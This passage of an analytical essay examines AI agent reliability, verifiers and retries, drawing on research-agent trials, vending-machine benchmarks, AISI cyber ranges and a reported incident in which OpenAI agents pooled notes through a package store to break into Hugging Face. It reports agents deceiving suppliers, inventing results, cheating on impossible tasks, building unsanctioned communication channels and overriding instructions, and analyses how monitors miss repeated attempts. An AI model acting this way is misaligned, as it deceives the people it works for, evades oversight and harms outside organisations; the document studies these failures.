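Neither critic offers an audit of the new code, and later bug reports are hard to interpret. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced fixes for 166 issues in October, but some of those may predate the port or come from new features. A Japanese developer's log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), lists four things that broke in the move to version 1.4. At least some of them look like deliberate changes, such as stricter rules for configuration files. The Rust version works well enough for wide use, but it's unclear how many faults the port left behind.

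### Research questions without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no test suite can judge. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

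The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. People had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the harness that kept crashing the agents' sessions. The researchers made the harness restart the sessions from the agents' project files. It restarted them 14 times in one project and five times in the other, apparently without much effect on the results.

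The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good initial ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent then argued from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind it was looking for could work.

The agents lacked a verifier for checking when the research was good enough and which changes had improved it. AI reviewers raised objections that often matched the authors', and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But the reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Checking whether a research design has become convincing is harder than rerunning a failing software test to see whether a change has fixed it.

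The reviewers' rejections also don't show that they could recognise good research, because they saw only bad papers. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. An operator who restarted the project until a reviewer approved might end up with a paper that had fooled the reviewer.

Checking worked better when results could be compared with something definite. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught all five.

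The agents could have reversed course by abandoning a failed approach and giving the question to a fresh helper, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They often redid experiments but never restarted the project.

The researchers also tried a setup closer to Carlini's loop on one of the questions. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a script that sent the agent back to work with a new review whenever it stopped early. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and showed many of the same weaknesses.

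The study is small, and the authors who graded the papers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also could not test Fable 5, the model behind the Bun port, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. But in an earlier experiment, the group's agent, with a similar harness and an older model, built and released an iPhone app on its own, which suggests that the type of task mattered more than the harness.

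## A supervising agent: the vending-machine businesses

A research project ends in a paper that someone can reject, but an agent running a business has no such endpoint. It has to order stock, set prices and answer customers every day, and the operator can't discard a bad month and start over. A supervisor that corrects the agent as it works might therefore help more than restarts. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has tried agents with and without a supervisor.

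### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the company's first test, a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine and orders from them by email. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A sub-agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. Sales depend on factors such as the price, the weather and the day of the week.

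The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold stock.

The researchers ran each model five times and had one person do the task for five hours:

| Who ran the business | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
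|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person (single run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Given the same instructions in all five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet either beat the person easily or made nothing. It made money in three runs and ended the other two with between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,400, four times what the person made. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the person had only reached day 67 when the session ended.

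### How one run fell apart

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered products and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it treated the goods as delivered, although they could still arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing to put in it.

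The agent had also misread the rules. It assumed it would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team and then wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed, before announcing that the business had closed.

The $2 fee still came out of the agent's account every day. The agent described this as theft and reported it to the FBI's internet crime centre. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. A later reply gave notice that the business was physically impossible under the laws of the universe. This went on for almost 700 messages, and the last reply was blank.

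### Why the agents rarely recovered

Most of the failures started with the same misunderstanding about deliveries, even in different models. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool commands as ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In each case the agent could have solved the original problem by checking the inventory again later.

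Few runs recovered once they had gone wrong. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived only after it had tried to stock them. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

The harness had something like a supervisor, since it sent a reminder whenever the agent failed to use a tool. But the reminder was always the same sentence telling the agent to continue. It didn't mention the delivery or the rules, so it couldn't correct the mistake.

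Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, long before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. These results are evidence against the idea that agents fail simply because their input keeps growing. Forgetting could still be a cause, because a full memory loses its oldest text each time something new comes in, and an agent might need that text weeks later.

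A simple program could have caught these failures by raising an alarm whenever the machine had sold nothing for five days. Restarting would have been cheap, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run lost only $24 of its starting money. A fresh agent might misread the next delivery in the same way, but three of the five runs avoided a collapse, so a few restarts would probably have been enough.

The new agent would have to learn the state of the business from the bank balance and the inventory, though. If it relied on the old agent's notes, it could read that the business had closed. A restart also wouldn't withdraw the emails, so in a real business the supplier would still have the threats and the FBI would still have the report.

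### Current results

All of this happened in early 2025, with models now long out of date. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of business and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI explains that the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

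These averages show that a typical run now stays in business far longer, but not how often a run still derails. Opus 5's published score would be the same if one of its five runs had ended with nothing and the other four had averaged about $14,000. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending businesses, makes a similar point, that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

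The newer agents also cause trouble that a sales alarm would miss. In Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version, several agents each run a machine. According to TechFeed, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't say so for a week. It also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers and ignored complaints that called for refunds.

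Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8, which earned less, showed none of the deception or power-seeking of other recent Claude models, although it still took part in some price-fixing. A supervisor that compared only bank balances would have chosen the agent that lied over Opus 4.8, but one model is not enough to show that honesty reduces earnings in this test.

### A manager for a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with real goods, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic describes this phase as a test of a whole small business rather than just a vending machine. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and no other agent supervised it.

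Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. For the second phase, the team moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as its chief executive.

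The CEO agent's job was to press Claudius to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. In one message, the CEO told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item could have a margin below 50%. The team hoped this would stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free goods.

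After the CEO arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. The CEO also refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO.

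The CEO refused only about one request in nine, so it could not have filtered out much. If half of the requests deserved approval and every refusal was correct, 56% of the approved requests would have been good, compared with 50% if the CEO had approved everything. The CEO may still have helped if Claudius offered fewer discounts because it had to ask first.

### What made the shop profitable

The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

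The tools also helped. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Claudius could track customers and orders in a database, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before it happened.

Another agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than the CEO partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

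The experiment can't measure how much each change contributed, because the team made them at overlapping times and also upgraded the model. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also started to tire of haggling with Claudius. Finding out whether the CEO helped at all would require comparing shops that differed only in whether they had one.

The supervising agent also needed oversight, and adding it made possible a failure that a single shopkeeper agent could not have had. The team sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Stricter instructions eventually stopped this.

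### Two agents with the same blind spots

An engineer once asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor the CEO objected, and the CEO called the idea brilliant and started working out the terms. Another staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the CEO cancelled the plan.

Anthropic writes that the CEO shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, and that this makes sense because both ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. Giving the CEO a different job title and a list of targets didn't remove that tendency. The result fits the evidence on voting, where copies of one model, and to a lesser extent different models, tended to make the same errors.

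A supervisor running the same model as the agent can still catch random errors like those MAKER's agents make. It will probably miss mistakes caused by the model not knowing something or by a persuasive customer.

This may be why procedures did better than the CEO. A displayed cost price doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and a rule that customers pay first protects the shop even if their story is convincing. In the onion case, the correction came from a person who knew something neither agent had considered. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, a staff member convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole group of colleagues had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a CEO. It announced that Mihir himself had been elected, and the team had to take back control.

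Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both the original setup and the one with a CEO. The reporters found various ways to get free goods.

Andon Labs still uses a lead agent but has changed its role. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with each location run by one agent or a group of agents. By June 2026 the company also ran a shop and a café. Fortune (2026) reports that in each of these businesses a lead agent acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers.

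This is closer to the division of labour that worked with Clothius than to a second opinion on every discount. Agents running on the same model can still share blind spots. But Andon Labs itself employs the two people who work full-time in the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the lead agent can't cost them their wages.

### A limit that more retries can't raise

How much an operator can gain from an unreliable supervisor depends on how often it lets bad work through. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability p, and that the verifier accepts every good result but also accepts a bad one with probability f. Each run then has three possible outcomes:

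1. It produces a good result, which the verifier accepts. This has probability p.
2. It produces a bad result, which the verifier accepts by mistake. This has probability (1 − p)f.
3. It produces a bad result, which the verifier rejects, and the operator tries again.

The operator stops at the first accepted result. The chance that this result is good is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1 / 0.145, or 69%. The operator needs about seven runs on average to get an accepted result, and nearly a third of accepted results are bad. Allowing a thousand retries instead of ten makes an accepted result more likely but doesn't change the 69%.

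| Success rate of a single run | Verifier accepts 20% of bad results | Accepts 5% | Accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

The harder the task, the better the verifier has to be. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, and the verifier catches 99 out of 100 bad results, about half the results it accepts will still be bad. If f, the rate at which the verifier accepts bad results, is zero, as it should be for a proof checker, every accepted result is good and retries don't have this limit.

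Under this formula, a verifier multiplies the odds that a result is good by 1/f, which is 20 when f is 5%. A second verifier with independent errors multiplies the odds by 20 again, raising the probability of a good result from 69% to 98%. If the second verifier accepts exactly the same bad results as the first, the probability stays at 69%, and Project Vend's CEO was probably closer to this case.

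This limit comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The formula above is a simple case of the model in their appendix. They tested it on two sets of short programming problems, using each set's original tests as the verifier and many more tests to find out which programs really worked. In one problem, a program had to pick out the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers and passed anyway, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

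Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. As a result, many of these models couldn't match what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt, however many times they tried.

Their results also show that retries can do worse than the formula suggests when tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they counted 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. At these rates, one attempt per problem gives an accepted program that is correct on 56% of problems and wrong on 11%. Unlimited attempts raise these figures to 72% and 28%. The extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than right ones because most problems still unsolved after the first attempt are hard.

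Stroebl and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the harm of a wrong result against the value of a right one. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, and in some cases zero, even if computing was free.

This matters for the tasks that GPT-5 failed in all of METR's runs. If an agent can't do a task at all, every accepted result is wrong, and a verifier with f = 5% will accept one after 20 attempts on average. An operator who retries until a result passes will eventually get a wrong one without warning.

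The study used short problems, tests written by people, and models that are now old. Newer models, which succeed more often, and better tests both raise the limit. But later work has found the same weakness in other verifiers. Bun's test suite missed at least 19 faults. Kim and colleagues' language-model graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so f is highest when the worker and the supervisor make the same mistakes.

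### Restoring a long-running model under watch

Model developers face the same question when an agent works for days and nobody reads every step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

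In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to share its results only in the company's Slack, but the model also published them on a public site, following the instructions of the project it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but no rollback could undo the disclosure because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring access, it built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

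Being able to pause the session matters a great deal when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of forbidden actions. If it only blocks the ones it catches, and the agent tries 20 times, at least one attempt gets through 64% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. If the monitor pauses the session at the first one it catches, that chance falls to 5%. The user then has to review the alert carefully, because approving it by reflex would let the agent try again.

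OpenAI tested the new system by putting the model back into a few situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these same failures, so the test is weaker evidence about new ones. The replays also didn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model didn't always try the same thing again. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor misses something or interrupts good work, or whether it runs on the same model as the agent. No circumvention was observed, but the monitor may have a blind spot that kept it from detecting any.

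OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Some such tuning is necessary. In the AgentRewind experiments, the action reviewer blocked so much that the agent completed fewer tasks. But a monitor that raises fewer alarms will usually miss more actions it should flag, unless it has become better at distinguishing them from acceptable ones.

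## Repeated attempts at a simulated network attack

An agent that keeps trying to get past OpenAI's monitor needs to succeed only once, as does someone trying to break into a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how often agents break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

### The Last Ones

The best-known range is "The Last Ones", which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

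In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Other models soon caught up. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Their joint assessment (CAISI, 2026) also mentions that four publicly released closed models had completed the range by then, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

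| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 83% | 97% |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 83% | 97% |
| Kimi K3, summer | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 41% | 65% |
| Best public closed model, summer | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

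The last two columns treat the observed rate as the true one and the attempts as independent. With only ten runs per model, the true rate could be very different. For an agent that finished 3 of 10, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

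### From one attempt to ten

It is safer to assume the runs are independent here than it was for benchmark averages, because all ten were attempts at the same network, and the agent sometimes took it over. The 30% may not apply to a different network, though. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower, and more attempts might not have helped.

Attempts may also build on one another, which would favour the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made against a target. Access left over from a failed attempt works like a checkpoint. Mythos Preview's failed runs ended at about step 18 of 32. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent with a 30% chance of completing the whole attack would have a 59% chance when starting after step 18.

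Each attempt at the attack is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. On average these models completed only part of the attack, and stronger ones may cost more. But even at ten times the Opus price, an agent that succeeded 30% of the time would cost less than $3,000 per success.

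An attacker could also spend the money on longer attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with a higher limit.

### Who needs to be reliable

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would be useless for running a payroll, since it would get five months in a row right only 0.2% of the time. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, 3 successes in 10 give a score of 0.16, while an agent that never gets into the network scores a perfect 1. The score indicates very little about how dangerous an agent is, because an attacker doesn't need any particular attempt to succeed.

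When an agent can attack a network repeatedly, the network's owner is the one who needs near-perfect reliability. To have a 90% chance of withstanding ten attempts, the owner needs each one to fail about 99% of the time. An agent too unreliable to meet any standard for office work can therefore still be a serious threat.

All of this assumes that the attacker can fail nine times and still make a tenth attempt.

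### What the range leaves out

An agent can fail any number of times on The Last Ones. AISI notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. CAISI adds that the builders included an intentional attack path. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access, but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

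A real attacker would also have to gain that first access and, with a closed model, get around the developer's safeguards. The testers had switched off those safeguards for the US models in the joint assessment. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The counts themselves may be somewhat too high, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

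The lack of defenders matters most for the retry calculation. A failed attempt on a real network leaves traces, and a security team that notices them can shut the intruder out and fix the weakness. Agents have broken into real organisations, including Hugging Face in July 2026, but tests on a range without defenders can't measure how often a second attempt would be possible.

### When a failed attempt can end the campaign

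Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the whole campaign. The attacker gets another try only after a failure that nobody acts on, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is p, the chance of succeeding on the second is p(1 − p)(1 − d), and so on. With no other limit on the number of attempts, these add up to

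p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%. Retries add only 16 percentage points to the chance of a single attempt, and the average campaign ends after about 1.5 attempts. If failures never ended the campaign, the chance of success over ten attempts would be 97%.

The formula is the same as for an operator with an unreliable verifier, with d in place of f, because detection ends the attacker's campaign just as a false acceptance ends the operator's search with a bad result.

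| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Eventual success if p = 10% | If p = 30% | If p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Occasional detection does little against a capable agent. If the owner reacts to one failed attempt in ten, the attacker still succeeds 81% of the time when p is 30%. Even an owner who reacts to every failure can't reduce the attacker's chance of success below p, because the first attempt may succeed.

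To do better, the owner has to stop attempts that are still in progress. If every attempt, including one that would have succeeded, has a 50% chance of being permanently stopped before it finishes, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 46% to 23%.

The Last Ones gives no estimate of d, and the right value depends on who is attacking. A criminal shut out of one network can move on to another. With a 46% chance of success at each of five similar networks, the criminal has a 95% chance of getting into at least one, provided the owners don't warn each other. An agent acting against its operator is in a weaker position, because a single alert traced back to it could lead the operator to shut it down everywhere.

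An attacker could also start ten attempts at once and hope that one finishes before anyone reacts. The formula doesn't cover this case. Ten simultaneous attempts are presumably easier to notice than one, but they leave the network's owner less time to respond.

### A harder network

AISI has since built a range that removes some of these weaknesses, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's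 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Unreliability made no difference to the results on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed consistently, so restarting it achieved nothing, even though it was already a strong attacker. A chart in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* shows it nearly completing The Last Ones on average. The newer models succeeded consistently on Zero Energy and didn't need restarts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this range between 74% and 100%.

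When p is close to 1, the attacker has hardly any failed attempts for the owner to notice, so d stops mattering. The owner then has to catch the first attempt while it is under way. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A security team that checks its alerts only the next morning could be too late.

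Nobody was watching for alerts on Zero Energy either. Help Net Security reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

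Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre stresses that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A separate evaluation suggests that evasion is improving more slowly than the ability to break in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses across a range of targets. But it scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score reflects how well agents avoid detection on real networks, p has risen sharply while d has barely changed.

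Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's results. The two may mean different things by "hardened", or the setup error may have made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended.

### Paying for retries on open mathematics problems

Mathematics has goals of the same kind but no defender. If a strong verifier rejects wrong proofs, d is zero, and an agent with any chance of finding a correct proof will eventually succeed.

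Epoch AI has tested this on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved 5 at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. That is about a hundred times the $429 cost of the same model's median run on Zero Energy.

Retries probably helped, since the total rose from two problems to five, but 63 of the 68 remained unsolved. If every problem had had the first run's 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, 24 attempts at each would have solved about half of them. It seems more likely that the model had a reasonable chance at a few problems and almost none at the rest. A success rate just above zero is also of little practical use, because if an attempt costs $100 and works one time in 10,000, a solution costs a million dollars on average.

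Retries are therefore worth more to someone who can choose among many targets. The money spent on the 68 problems produced five results for a mathematician who would be happy to solve any of them, but most likely nothing for one who cared about a single problem. An attacker who wants to get into one well-protected network may be like the mathematician with a single problem. But many attackers would settle for any network with something worth stealing, and Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own.

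## Agents that pooled their runs: the Hugging Face incident

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and each attempt on them started from scratch. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, by sharing what they found. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, and no operator arranged the notes, handovers and division of labour that kept the attack going as individual runs ended.

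OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How separate runs found one another

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Some had enough budget to run for days.

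About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because the named weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, despite many attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents that got stuck on an impossible task started looking for a way to cheat.

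All the agents could install software from a shared package store. Late on 8 July, one of them realised it could leave messages there and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board.

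### The break-in

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check how each agent got its flag and fail those that had cheated. So they wanted to know exactly how the grading worked, and some thought private datasets on Hugging Face might contain clues.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon a third agent ran its own code on one of the servers. According to OpenAI, the group went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. It ran code on 41 servers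 and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut off its access on 13 July.

From the outside, the intrusion looked like the work of a single attacker. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and blamed "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. No single run had to stay competent through all of them, so an estimate of one agent's time horizon based on the attack would probably have been too high.

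### Knowledge that outlived a run

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after its first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, the text a model produces before acting, the new agent referred to its "predecessor" and noted one piece of work it no longer needed to do.

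This is much like the restarts with notes in the AgentRewind experiments, or the progress files that Carlini told his agents to keep, except that nobody had told these agents to write anything down for a successor.

The board also protected agents' notes from crashes. Now and then an agent's container, the sealed-off environment it worked in, crashed and went back to an earlier state, along with the agent's memory. Messages on the board survived, so agents began backing up their notes there. After one reset, an agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. These backups probably helped a lot, given how badly AgentRewind's agents did without notes.

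OpenAI traces the first message board to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in the package store. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased every message, but two days later new agents had set up another board. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Replacing the store deleted the agents' findings but did not change the model's tendency to share them.

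Findings also passed from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that OpenAI's earlier agents had left in the store, and they used it to regain administrator access there, even though the earlier agents had left nothing running for them.

### Dividing up the work

PHASEONE10841's successor decided it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many of those agents passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

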